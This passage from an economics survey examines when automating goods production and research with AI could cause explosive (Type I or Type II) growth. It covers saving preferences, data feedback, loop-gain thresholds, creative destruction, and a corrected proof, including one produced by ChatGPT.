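where r is the return on capital, here A - d, and δ is the rate at which people discount the future. If A grows exponentially, so eventually does the right-hand side, since dividing by a constant θ cannot stop the rise. Consumption therefore grows double-exponentially, and people must be saving enough to make that possible. For θ above 1, the saving rate approaches 1/θ in the long run, which is a half if θ = 2 and a tenth if θ = 10. A saving rate of a tenth delays the explosion without preventing it.

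The objection succeeds under different preferences. Trammell and Korinek concede that growth could stay bounded if θ rose without limit, and quickly enough, as people grew richer. This would describe people whose wants are nearly satisfied. By the condition above, if θ rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, growth is still double-exponential, though the growth rate rises half as fast. If θ rises in proportion to consumption raised to any positive power ε, the growth rate of consumption levels off at g/ε.

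With ε = 1, growth returns to 2 percent a year, but this requires extreme preferences. If θ is 2 today, it will be 200 for people who consume a hundred times as much, and consuming another 1 percent would make an extra dollar 86 percent less valuable to them. With ε = 0.1, θ rises only from 2 to 3.2 over the same hundredfold increase, and growth levels off at 20 percent a year. Such a slow change in θ would be hard to detect in present saving behaviour. The objection is therefore serious against growth rates that rise forever, but much weaker against growth far above today's.

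In Ray and Mookherjee's proof, income grows without limit even if only one group of households is patient enough to keep saving. Capital in the example initially returns 28 percent a year. At that return, people keep getting richer if they value next year's satisfaction at more than 78 percent of this year's.

### When production generates its own data

In all these cases, making more goods does not improve technology. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) drop this assumption in *Data-Driven Automation*. AI systems learn from records of work, such as a law firm's past cases or video of surgery, and the economy produces more of these records when it produces more goods. This leads to a Type II explosion without a research sector.

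Farboodi and colleagues assume that each unit of a task adds one unit of data about that task. Data never lose their value, and all firms can use them for free. The productivity of machines at a task rises in proportion to D^η, where D is the stock of data and η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of data raises productivity by less than the one before. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. For the result with growing capital, the model also assumes that all tasks are alike and that data from one task are useless for another.

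As data accumulate, machines become cheaper than people at a growing share of tasks. Once they do nearly everything, output is approximately Y = AK with A = D^η, leaving out a constant. Two equations then describe the economy:

dD/dt = D^η K

dK/dt = s D^η K - dK

When D is large, depreciation is small compared with the other terms. Capital then grows by about s units for every unit of new data, so K is roughly sD. Putting this into the first equation gives

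dD/dt = s D^(1+η)

This is the power law with p = η, which is positive, so data, capital and output all become infinite at a finite date. Strongly diminishing returns to data delay this blow-up but do not prevent it. If sA starts at 8.3 percent, as in the earlier example, and depreciation is ignored, the blow-up comes after 24 years with η = 0.5, after 60 years with η = 0.2 and after 240 years with η = 0.05.

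An explosion requires both data and capital to accumulate. If the stock of data is fixed, capital grows at a constant rate at most. If the stock of capital is fixed, output growth falls towards zero and automation slows down. Farboodi and colleagues find that the share of tasks left to people then shrinks only as a power of time. With η = 0.2, halving this share takes about 15 times as long as has already passed.

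The model is an exception to the Type I result because goods production is doing the job of research. Rewritten as an idea equation, the growth of technology is

dA/dt = η K A^(2-1/η)

which corresponds to a capital exponent in research of 1 and a difficulty parameter of β = 1/η - 1. With η = 0.2, β is 4, so improvements become harder to find very quickly, yet growth is still Type II.

In the model, the explosion can occur even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, because data eventually make machines cheaper than people at every task, so human labor no longer limits growth. A collapse in saving does not stop the explosion either. With the preferences described above and constant θ, the saving rate approaches 1/((1+η)θ), which is 42 percent if θ = 2 and η = 0.2.

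The more doubtful assumption is that data can raise productivity without limit. Farboodi and colleagues base it on the finding that language models' errors fall as a power law in the amount of training data. They then assume that productivity is one divided by the error, perhaps raised to some power, which they call a substantial assumption. Output per machine would therefore grow without limit as the error rate approached zero. But in many jobs, an error rate close to zero would mean only that the machine almost never makes a mistake. Its time between failures could become infinite while its output barely changed. If data could raise productivity, A, only up to some maximum, the economy would eventually have Y = AK with a fixed A, and its growth rate would be constant.

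## Automating research only

In this scenario, machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. Automation has usually reached low-skilled work first, but Trammell and Korinek cite a study in which, among 11 occupational groups, scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. They find the effect on growth harder to predict than when machines make the goods. The effect may be quite moderate in the long run, or it could be a Type II growth explosion.

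### From ideas to capital and back

The simplest goods equation in which labour is essential sets α to zero:

Y = AL

People save a share s of output and turn it into research machines, which do all the research:

dK/dt = sAL - dK

dA/dt = K^λ A^(1-β)

Machines cannot build machines in this economy. Capital grows only because better ideas let each worker produce more, so that there is more output to save. The extra capital finds further ideas, and these raise output again. If capital stays in proportion to output, K can be replaced by AL in the idea equation, which gives

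dA/dt ∝ L^λ A^(1+λ-β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With a constant population this is the power law with p = λ-β. Technology that is 1 percent better brings 1 percent more capital, which raises the growth rate of technology by λ percent, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β percent. Growth is Type II if λ exceeds β.

Aghion and colleagues consider the case λ = 1 in Example 2 of their paper. They write the idea equation as dA/dt = K A^φ and show that technology becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0. Since φ = 1-β, this condition means that β is below 1, and therefore below λ.

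Their proof does not assume that capital stays in proportion to output, which matters because capital takes time to build. With depreciation left out and sL set to 1, the growth rates of technology and capital are

gA = (K/A) A^φ

gK = A/K

When the two are multiplied, K cancels out, leaving gA × gK = A^φ. Technology must also eventually grow faster than capital. If both grew at the same rate, K/A would be constant, and so would gK, but gA would keep rising with A^φ, which is a contradiction. Because gA is the larger of the two rates, its square is greater than A^φ, so

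gA > A^(φ/2)

Even if technology grew at exactly this rate, it would follow a power law with p = φ/2 and reach infinity at a finite date.

For other values of λ, the hyperbola that solves both equations has p = (λ-β)/(1+λ). The delay in building capital therefore leaves the condition for Type II unchanged but weakens the acceleration. For example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, the blow-up would come after 100 years if capital kept pace with output, but comes after 200 years on the hyperbola, where capital lags.

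### Weaker feedback

If λ is below β, each round of the loop is weaker than the one before. With a constant population, technology still advances forever, but only as a power of time, and its growth rate falls towards zero. Automation slows this decline. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology that initially grows at 2 percent a year doubles in 75 years with automation, compared with 117 years if a fixed number of people do the research.

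A growing population changes the outcome because more workers produce more research machines. The growth rate of technology is constant if L^λ rises as fast as A^(β-λ). If the population grows at rate n, technology grows at rate λn/(β-λ) in the long run, compared with λn/β when people do the research.

If λ equals β, the growth rate of technology depends only on the number of workers, not on the level of technology. Technology therefore grows exponentially when the population is constant. If the population grows exponentially, the growth rate of technology does too, which is a Type I explosion.

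| Returns to research | Constant population | Population growing at rate n |
|---|---|---|
| λ below β | growth rate falls towards zero | constant growth of λn/(β-λ) |
| λ equal to β | exponential growth | Type I |
| λ above β | Type II | Type II |

### Estimates for the whole economy

When people do the research and growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at one third, well below the value of 1 at which explosions begin.

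With a ratio of one third, automating research raises long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Both figures are below today's 2 percent because the research workforce has been growing faster than the population, which cannot continue forever.

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that such estimates exaggerate how quickly ideas get harder to find. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10 to 37 percent. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, this expansion lowered the average ability of graduates, and of the researchers among them. Lower average ability would then explain part of the decline in ideas per researcher.

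Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher. Earnings also became more unequal among graduates as colleges expanded. Ekerdt and Wu attribute all of this rise in inequality to a wider range of ability, which is a strong assumption, and conclude that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent. In a 2026 appendix, they put the fall at 53 percent by 2021.

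Trammell and Korinek put the corrected λ/β at about 0.6. This is still below 1, so automating research alone would not cause an explosion, but it would raise long-run growth from 0.6 times population growth to 1.5 times.

The November 2024 draft by Ekerdt and Wu has a higher corrected ratio. The number of researchers grew by 2.6 percent a year, so if technology grew by 1.5 percent, the ratio is 0.58 before any correction. Falling ability took about 1.2 percentage points off the growth of research effort, leaving 1.4 percent, which raises the ratio to 1.08. Applying the same proportional correction to the estimate of one third gives about three fifths. That estimate starts lower because it uses wage-adjusted research spending since the 1930s, which grew by about 4 percent a year.

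Taken literally, a ratio of 1.08 means Type II growth, since λ is slightly larger than β. But with λ = 1 and an initial growth rate of 2 percent, the blow-up would be more than 700 years away. The ratio is also sensitive to its inputs. If technology had grown by 1.2 percent a year instead of 1.5, the corrected ratio would be 0.86. An earlier draft by Ekerdt and Wu estimated the fall in ability at 60 percent, which would make the ratio about 1.5 and put the blow-up within roughly 150 years. The economy-wide data therefore do not show whether the ratio is above 1, but they give little support to an explosion within a few decades.

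### Why machines might get better returns

The correction for ability matters for AI because a laboratory could expand automated research by running more copies of its best system, without adding less able researchers. Trammell and Korinek give further reasons why estimates from human research might be too low.

λ could be higher for machines than for people if AI systems benefit from being larger. More human research means more separate brains, which can exchange information only slowly, whereas more computing power could go into a larger, well-integrated system. Trammell and Korinek compare this to the growth of cities. Someone who assumed that every additional person had to live on a separate farm would underestimate the benefits of a larger population.

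AI might also face a lower β. In a model by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues, progress comes from combining existing ideas, and it slows partly because people can consider only small combinations at once. Aghion and colleagues note that human researchers must learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field, which might be easier for a machine. However, they expect AI to face the same problem as people if the easy discoveries are running out.

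Evidence from patents fits both the decline in ability and the growing burden of knowledge. In Ekerdt and Wu's appendix, patents by inventors who started in the 2010s receive roughly 40 percent fewer citations than patents by those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for year, field and team size. They acknowledge that later inventors may be just as able but have more to learn. The distinction may not matter much for automated research, since AI could plausibly avoid both problems.

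Estimates of λ/β for computer chips and AI software are above 1, which would matter most if AI research mainly improved AI itself. But Trammell and Korinek point out that many improvements come from experience in making and using things. If so, even many brilliant virtual researchers would eventually run short of new information from the economy. This information might grow only in proportion to output, however fast computing power grew.

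### A temporary surge

Even if λ is well below β, growth could be very fast for a while, because automation could raise research effort far faster than population growth does. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, a pace that increases it tenfold in less than three years.

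Suppose research effort immediately rises tenfold and then grows in proportion to output, with a constant population, λ = 1 and β = 3. If technology was growing by 2 percent a year before, its growth rate jumps to 20 percent. The rate halves within two and a half years and is back at 2 percent after about 22 years. By then technology has improved 3.2-fold, compared with 1.6-fold if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

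With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the ratio is the same, but growth jumps only to 6.3 percent and takes 34 years to return to 2 percent. By then, technology has again improved 3.2-fold. So the ratio λ/β determines the size of the gain, and λ determines how quickly it arrives. Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio, so their result is little help in predicting how dramatic a surge would feel.

The surge could also last longer than in this example. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US output, so research capital could grow much faster than the economy for some time before a shortage of workers to build it limited its growth. Trammell and Korinek add that the surge could speed up the invention of machines that replace people in goods production. The acceleration might then become permanent, but only because goods production would be automated as well as research.

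### Limits on parallel research

So far, growth has stayed steady despite a growing research workforce because ideas get harder to find. Economists call models with this explanation semi-endogenous. Rival models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate (β = 0). These models need another explanation for why growth did not speed up as the number of researchers rose.

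There may be a limit to how fast research can advance technology, however many researchers there are. Trammell and Korinek model this with a growth rate of technology, f(S), that rises with the number of researchers, S, but never exceeds some maximum. This could happen if experiments must be done in sequence, so that additional teams have to wait for the same results. Replacing S with K moves the growth rate closer to the maximum, but it then levels off, so neither type of explosion occurs.

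This explanation is hard to rule out with the estimates above. A λ/β of one third could mean that both parameters are large, as when ideas quickly get harder to find. It could also mean that both are close to zero, as when additional researchers contribute almost nothing, which would resemble a ceiling.

Better technology could raise the maximum by speeding up experiments, for example through faster instruments or accurate simulations. Trammell and Korinek multiply f(K) by a function h(A), which describes how the maximum changes as technology advances. If h rises as any positive power of A, growth is Type II even though additional machines eventually stop helping. If h rises with the logarithm of A, growth is Type I. If h levels off, there is no explosion. Trammell and Korinek say that the shape of h is currently speculative.

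### More products instead of faster progress

In most models in the rival group, growth stays steady because firms develop more kinds of goods as the population rises, so the number of researchers working on each one stays the same. Young introduced this approach in *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998). In these models, additional automated researchers could design new brands of pencil instead of making pencils cheaper at an increasing rate.

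Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, identifies a strange implication of these models. If a constant number of researchers per product gives exponential growth, then dropping some products and moving their researchers to the rest gives faster growth. Almost all of the models also assume that large enough quantities of some products can make up for the loss of others. Society could therefore become enormously richer just by shrinking the range of goods and subsidizing research on those that remained. Taken literally, most of the models imply that output could become infinite in an arbitrarily short time.

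It seems unlikely that every government and company has overlooked such an opportunity. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, a 2026 working paper on the same problem, estimates that permanently returning to the product variety of early modern times would be as beneficial as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of consumption. It concludes that growing product variety is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

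According to Trammell, the models leave two possibilities. One is that additional research on any single product has severely diminishing returns, as in Young's model, where the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. That rate has no strict upper limit, so automated research could still produce Type I growth. But doubling it from a starting point of 10 million researchers on a product would require about 10^113 researchers, so in practice there is a ceiling. Trammell finds a ceiling fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. The 2026 working paper calls returns that diminish this severely "empirically questionable".

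Alternatively, the economy may have wasted most of its research on unnecessary variety, though Trammell considers this much less plausible. If it has, automated researchers could cause a Type II explosion simply by coordinating on fewer products, even if they were no cleverer or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most of the fall in progress per researcher, but many growth theorists disagree. This dispute widens the range of plausible outcomes in both directions.

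### Creative destruction

Another limit comes from the profits that pay for research. Firms invest in a new product because they expect to earn more than their competitors until someone invents a better one. Joseph Schumpeter called this replacement of old products by new ones creative destruction. If research becomes faster, firms have less time to earn back the cost of each product.

Suppose a successful product earns 1 million dollars a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. If a better product displaces it after ten years on average, it is worth about 6.7 million dollars at the start. If the average is one year, it is worth about 950,000 dollars, and if it is one month, about 83,000. If developing a product costs a million dollars, firms will stop investing well before the pace of innovation reaches one product a month, even if they have enough machines to do the research.

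Cheaper research would loosen this limit, since a firm can accept a shorter period of profit if development costs less. But the rate of innovation could rise without bound only if the cost of each innovation fell towards zero relative to its yearly profit. Trammell and Korinek note that many models of creative destruction already treat capital as the only input to research. Growth does not explode in these models because the reward for innovation limits its pace.

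In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues present a model in which AI could stop growth. Each innovation takes two steps. First, a new general-purpose technology appears as a by-product of using the previous one, and then human researchers find a product that puts it to use. AI speeds up only the first step. They conclude that if this step becomes instantaneous, human research falls to zero because any new product would soon be replaced, and growth ends.

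The equations in the appendix do not support such a strong conclusion. A new product can displace the current one only after people complete the second step. If they stopped doing research, the current product would earn profits forever, and a successful innovation would be so valuable that some people would return to research. With an instantaneous first step, the equations imply that human research falls but stays above zero if it was above zero before.

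For example, suppose each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, and output rises with the square root of the labour in production. The first step takes ten years on average, and the second would take five if everyone worked on it. In equilibrium the second step takes 6.7 years, and growth is 1.1 percent a year. If AI eliminates the wait for the first step, human research falls by about two fifths and the second step lengthens to 11.6 years. Creative destruction therefore cancels much of the benefit of AI, but a full cycle still shortens from 16.7 to 11.6 years, and growth rises to 1.6 percent.

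The model also leaves half of the innovation process to people, so it does not describe fully automated research. Aghion and colleagues say that growth could become explosive again if AI performed the second step too. Even then, private firms would need a reason to pay for ever faster replacement of their own products. Governments could provide that reason through prizes or direct funding. Creative destruction is therefore a weaker barrier than a ceiling on parallel research, which no amount of money would remove.

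## Automating both goods production and research

Aghion and colleagues show by example that machines can cause a Type II growth explosion even when goods production and research are both only partly automated. Better ideas raise output and therefore the stock of capital, and more capital produces more ideas. The machines in the example must perform enough of the tasks, but they do not have to be cleverer than people.

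The example uses the goods equation and the idea equation, with a constant number of workers L and researchers S:

dK/dt = s A^σ K^α L^(1-α) - dK

dA/dt = K^ξ S^λ A^(1-β)

Both α and ξ lie between 0 and 1, so people still do some of the work in each sector. Growth is Type II if the loop gain

γ = σξ / ((1-α)β)

is above 1.

### What the loop gain measures

The loop gain is the product of two fractions, σ/(1-α) and ξ/β.

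The fraction σ/(1-α) measures how strongly ideas affect capital. If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by σ percent at once. With a constant saving rate, capital eventually rises by σ percent too, which raises output by another ασ percent, and so on. In total, capital rises by σ/(1-α) percent. With σ = 1, this is 1.5 percent if machines do a third of goods tasks and 10 percent if they do nine tenths.

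The fraction ξ/β measures how strongly capital affects ideas. With 1 percent more capital, research produces ξ percent more ideas a year, so technology moves ahead of its previous path. But each 1 percent of lead lowers technology's growth rate by β percent, because ideas become harder to find. The lead therefore stops widening when it reaches ξ/β percent. With ξ = 0.5 and β = 3, the lead stops at a sixth of a percent.

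With α = 1/3 and these values for research, γ is 1.5 × 1/6, or 0.25. An improvement of 1 percent leads to further improvements of 0.25 percent, 0.06 percent and so on, and the total approaches 1.33 percent. If γ were 2, the further improvements would be 2 percent, 4 percent, 8 percent and so on.

The same threshold follows from the conditions under which the growth rates of capital and technology, gK and gA, rise. Without depreciation, gK rises if σgA is greater than (1-α)gK, and gA rises if ξgK is greater than βgA. If σ = 1 and α, ξ and β are all one half, then γ = 2. Capital then accelerates as long as it grows less than twice as fast as technology, and technology accelerates as long as capital grows faster than it. Both accelerate if, for example, capital grows 1.5 times as fast as technology.

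With γ = 0.25, as in the calculation above, capital's growth rate rises only if capital grows less than 1.5 times as fast as technology, and technology's growth rate rises only if capital grows more than six times as fast as technology. These conditions cannot both hold, so the feedback cannot keep both growth rates rising.

When γ = 1, the economy has what Aghion and colleagues call constant returns to accumulable factors (the inputs it can build up, capital and ideas). With a constant population, output grows exponentially if γ = 1 and only as a power of time if γ is below 1. With a growing population, γ = 1 gives Type I growth and a lower γ gives steady exponential growth, as when machines do only the research.

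### An error in the original proof

Rising growth rates are not enough to establish Type II, since they also occur in a Type I explosion. Aghion and colleagues tried to close this gap with the method that they had used for fully automated research. They multiplied the two growth rates, which gives, with all constants set to 1,

gA × gK = K^(ξ+α-1) A^(σ-β)

When machines do all the research and people make all the goods, capital drops out of this product if λ = 1. Here both variables remain. Aghion and colleagues used a series of inequalities to replace capital with technology, and concluded that if technology grows faster than capital, then

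gA > A^((γ-1)/2)

The economist Philip Trammell noticed that the argument was wrong and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones, one of the example's three authors, has since marked the last step as wrong in an annotated copy of the chapter.

A numerical example shows that the inequality can be false. Suppose σ = 1, β = 0.5, and machines do a tenth of goods tasks and nine tenths of research tasks. The loop gain is then 2, and the printed formula implies that the growth rate of technology rises at least as fast as the square root of A. It actually rises with the fourth root. After technology improves another 10,000-fold, its growth rate is about 10 times higher instead of at least 100 times. The error does not affect the conclusion that growth is Type II, because any positive exponent leads to a blow-up.

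Multiplying the growth rates is more useful after raising each to a suitable power:

gK^β × gA^σ = K^(σξ - (1-α)β)

Technology now drops out, and the exponent on capital is positive exactly when γ > 1. A complete proof must also rule out one growth rate rising while the other falls.

### The proof from ChatGPT

In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) recalls being pleased that Trammell's proof was not trivial but suspecting that a cleaner one existed. Jones had long thought that finding it would be an excellent test of AI models. On 13 December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a proof that Jones calls elegant.

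The two equations are hard to solve because each variable affects its own growth as well as the other's. Capital faces diminishing returns in its own accumulation, through K^α, and technology makes its own progress harder, through A^(1-β). ChatGPT removed both complications by following different quantities:

k = K^(1-α)

a = A^β

If technology is constant and nothing wears out, k grows in a straight line even though K grows along a curve. With α = 0.5, for example, capital eventually grows as the square of time, so its square root, k, grows by the same amount each year. When Jones asked how one might have thought of using k, ChatGPT answered that it is a standard method for Bernoulli equations, in which a variable's rate of change depends on a power of the variable itself.

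By the chain rule, dk/dt is (1-α)K^(-α) times dK/dt, and the factor K^(-α) cancels the K^α in the capital equation. The same thing happens with technology. Without depreciation, the equations become

dk/dt = c1 a^n, with n = σ/β

da/dt = c2 k^m, with m = ξ/(1-α)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants that depend on saving, the workforce and the number of researchers. Each quantity now grows at a speed that depends only on the other one. The product of the two exponents, mn, is the loop gain γ.

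The next step is to express k in terms of a, so that one equation is left. ChatGPT differentiated the equation for a again, eliminated k and integrated the result. A quicker way to obtain the same relation is to divide the first equation by the second, which gives

c2 k^m dk = c1 a^n da

Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) equals a constant times a^(n+1), plus another constant. Since a keeps rising without limit, the added constant eventually becomes unimportant, and k is roughly proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this into the equation for a gives, once a is large enough,

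da/dt ≥ C a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

for some positive constant C.

The blow-up integral of this power law is finite if η > 1. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to mn > 1, the condition γ > 1. So a becomes infinite at a finite date, and technology, capital and output do too. For example, if α = ξ = β = 1/2 and σ = 1, then n = 2, m = 1 and η = 1.5.

The inequality proves that a loop gain above 1 is sufficient for Type II. A gain above 1 is also necessary, because the relation between k and a is exact. If γ is 1 or less, so is η, which makes the blow-up integral infinite and keeps technology finite at every date.

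Depreciation adds a term to the equation for k that is proportional to k. ChatGPT first leaves this term out of its proof, then argues that it cannot prevent the blow-up because the feedback term a^n eventually dominates it. A comparison makes the argument more precise. If capital wears out at 5 percent a year, the economy loses at most about 5 percent of it within one year. During that year, the economy does at least as well as one whose capital never wears out but whose research machines are 5 percent less effective.

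When γ is above 1, an economy without depreciation reaches infinity sooner if it starts with more advanced technology. Technology also keeps advancing in an economy with depreciation, because people continue to produce output and capital never falls to zero. Eventually, it is so advanced that an economy starting from the same point without depreciation would reach infinity within a year, and the economy with depreciation must then do so too. Depreciation can therefore delay the blow-up, but it does not change the threshold.

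### How much automation is enough?

With σ = 1, the condition γ > 1 becomes

α > 1 - ξ/β

If machines do all the research, capital's exponent in research, ξ, equals λ. If λ/β is also one third, the estimate for the whole economy, Type II growth requires α to be above 2/3. If ξ is only half of λ, α must be above 5/6.

Trammell and Korinek put capital's current share of income at 33 percent, and in a Cobb-Douglas model this share equals α. For α to pass the threshold of 2/3, machines would have to take over half of the goods tasks that people still do, and for it to pass 5/6, three quarters of them. At today's α, even full automation of research gives a loop gain of only 0.5.

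The table uses λ = 1 and β = 3, so full research automation means ξ = 1 and half automation means ξ = 0.5. The blow-up dates assume that technology is growing by 2 percent a year and that capital is already growing at the faster rate the hyperbola requires. If capital starts out growing more slowly, the blow-up comes later.

| Capital exponent in goods (α) | Loop gain, all research automated | Years to blow-up | Loop gain, half of research automated | Years to blow-up |
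|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | never | 0.25 | never |
| 2/3 | 1 | never | 0.5 | never |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 650 | 0.56 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 150 | 0.83 | never |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 79 | 1.67 | 150 |
| 1 | no limit | 50 | no limit | 50 |

The dates come from the power law with

p = β(γ-1) / (1 + ξ/(1-α))

The term ξ/(1-α) reflects the time it takes to build capital, which again delays the blow-up without moving the threshold. For α = 0.9 and fully automated research, the blow-up comes after 79 years, compared with about seven if capital always kept pace with output.

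Passing the threshold does not cause a sudden jump in growth if the population is also growing. Suppose machines do all the research, λ/β is one third and the population grows by 1 percent a year. As long as α is below 2/3, output per person grows in the long run at

(1/3) / (2/3 - α) percent a year

This growth rate is 1 percent at today's α of one third, 5 percent if α is 0.6 and 20 percent if it is 0.65. An economy just below the threshold can therefore eventually grow very quickly, while one just above it may not reach its blow-up date for centuries. Whether γ is 0.95 or 1.05 affects the type of growth but may make little difference to people alive at the time.

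Partial automation of goods production already makes a Type II explosion easier to reach. If people made all the goods, automated research would cause one only if λ/β were above 1. With α at one third, λ/β needs to be above only 2/3. If λ/β is 0.6, a value that corrects for the falling ability of researchers, the loop gain under full research automation would be 0.9 today, and α would have to rise only to 0.4 to bring the gain to 1. At the higher corrected value of 1.08, fully automating research would be enough without any automation of goods production.

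So the result does not imply that nearly all human work must disappear before a Type II explosion can begin. But the required level of automation is very sensitive to λ/β, which economists have not measured precisely. It also depends on both equations being Cobb-Douglas. If tasks were even slightly harder to substitute for one another, labour would eventually hold growth back.

### When rising automation crosses the threshold

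Aghion and colleagues treat the levels of automation as fixed. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let them rise over time. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task people can.

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to perform them. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do. The index rises exponentially, roughly as computing power has. Goods production and research have different mixtures of simple and complex tasks, so the same index value can correspond to 80 percent automation in one sector and 50 percent in the other.

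At each value of the index, α is the share of goods tasks that machines can do and ξ is the share of research tasks. Korinek and Suh prove that technology and output become infinite at a finite date once the index has risen far enough that

ξ / ((1-α)β) > 1

This is the loop gain with σ = 1. The proof assumes a constant saving rate, no depreciation, a fixed split of capital between the two sectors, and a fixed workforce in each.

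Because α and ξ keep changing, the earlier proof does not apply directly. Korinek and Suh instead start with an economy in which automation stops as soon as it passes the threshold. Its loop gain stays constant and above 1, so by the earlier proof its output becomes infinite at a finite date. An economy in which automation continues produces at least as much from the same capital and technology, so its output must also become infinite, no later than that date.

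If machines do the same share x of tasks in both sectors, the condition becomes x > β/(1+β). The exponents on capital and labour in Korinek and Suh's research equation sum to 1, so a λ/β of one third corresponds to β = 3, and machines must do more than three quarters of the tasks in each sector. If research is harder to automate, machines must do a larger share of goods tasks. With 30 percent of research tasks automated, for instance, that share must exceed 90 percent.

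Full automation may never arrive in this model. If task complexity has no upper limit, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year without ever finishing. They still cross the threshold for Type II growth at a finite date. Suppose that machines start with a third of the tasks in each sector and each year take over 2 percent of those that people still do. They reach the threshold, three-quarters of tasks, after about 49 years.

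Workers benefit in this version of the model. Korinek and Suh show that the value of an extra worker's output in goods production also goes to infinity, even though labour's share of income may be falling. In a simulation with optimal saving, output and wages rise ever more steeply for ten years, and the singularity follows soon after. The date depends on an assumed pace of automation and is not a forecast.

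To prove the result, Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1, though they assume a lower value in most of the paper. They also expect fixed resources to limit production and research eventually, but say that a model combining those limits with automated research is beyond the paper's scope.

### Which combinations lead to an explosion

When machines do all goods tasks, 1-α is zero and the loop gain is undefined, so this case needs separate treatment. Output is AK, and without depreciation capital grows at the rate sA, so K^ξ grows at the rate ξsA. Comparing this with the growth of A^β, as in ChatGPT's proof, shows that K^ξ eventually becomes proportional to A^(1+β). The growth rate of technology is proportional to K^ξ/A^β, so it eventually becomes proportional to A. This is the power law with p = 1, no matter how small ξ is or how large β is.

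Growth is thus Type II for any positive capital exponent in research, provided machines can at least replace themselves as they wear out. If the exponent is small, however, the explosion can still take a long time to arrive. In the earlier example, the economy saves a quarter of its output, and capital initially grows by 3.3 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. Suppose that β is 3, ξ is only 0.1, and a constant number of researchers do the remaining work.

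Technology quadruples after a little over 200 years, compared with 1,050 years if machines play no part in research. By then, output is growing by almost 30 percent a year. The singularity comes after roughly 350 years, so growth exceeds 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth, for more than a century beforehand.

The next table covers all combinations, assuming σ = 1, a constant population and Cobb-Douglas production in both sectors. "Neither" includes exponential growth, which occurs when γ = 1.

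| Automation of goods production | No research automated (ξ = 0) | Part of research automated | All research automated (ξ = λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level (α = 1/3) | Neither | Type II if ξ/β is above 2/3, otherwise neither | Type II if λ/β is above 2/3, otherwise neither |
| Partial, above today's level (α between 1/3 and 1) | Neither | Type II if ξ/β is above 1-α, otherwise neither | Type II if λ/β is above 1-α, otherwise neither |
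| Full (α = 1) | Type I, if human research keeps improving technology | Type II for any positive ξ | Type II |

These results would change if technology could grow only at a constant rate, however much capital went into research. Full automation of goods production would then give Type I growth in all three columns. With partial automation, growth would settle at a constant rate, so it would be neither type.

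Trammell and Korinek's summary table gives the same results for the main cases. It lists double-exponential growth (Type I) when machines take over only goods production, and hyperbolic growth (Type II) when they take over research as well. The table lists two exceptions to the second result, both involving a fixed natural resource. If the resource combines with other inputs in Cobb-Douglas form, growth falls short of Type II only when research feedback is very weak. If the resource is harder to replace than that, the outcomes are the same as when machines take over only research, so Type II requires strong research feedback.

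For automated research alone, Trammell and Korinek distinguish weak, intermediate and strong feedback, which a note to their table defines by whether λ/(λ-β) is below, equal to or above 1. This must be a misprint for λ/β, because λ/(λ-β) cannot equal 1 when β is positive. With that correction, strong feedback gives Type II growth, as in the table above, but requires λ/β to be above 1. This condition is stricter than the one in the table above because Trammell and Korinek assume that labour limits goods production, which has the same effect as setting α to zero.

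Because Trammell and Korinek allow for a growing population, they list a higher constant growth rate for weak feedback and a Type I explosion for intermediate feedback. Their summary has no entry for partial automation of both sectors, but in the text they give the condition for a Type II explosion in that case as ξ/(1-α) > β, which is the same as γ > 1 with σ = 1.

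## Feedback between software, hardware and other research

The loop gain treats technology as a single quantity that all research improves and all production uses. For the whole economy, λ/β is about one third, too low for automated research to cause an explosion at today's level of goods automation. But the ratio is about 5 for computer chips and probably above 1 for AI software. Progress in some fields also helps research in others. Better chips make it cheaper to design drugs, train AI systems and develop the next chips, while better detergent does not speed up research. If AI first automates research in the fields that make AI cheaper, a model with one economy-wide technology level can fail to predict an explosion.

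### Two fields that improve AI

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields, each with its own returns, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Automation starts two feedback loops in their model. In the technological loop, progress in one field spreads through the others and eventually makes research in the first field more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

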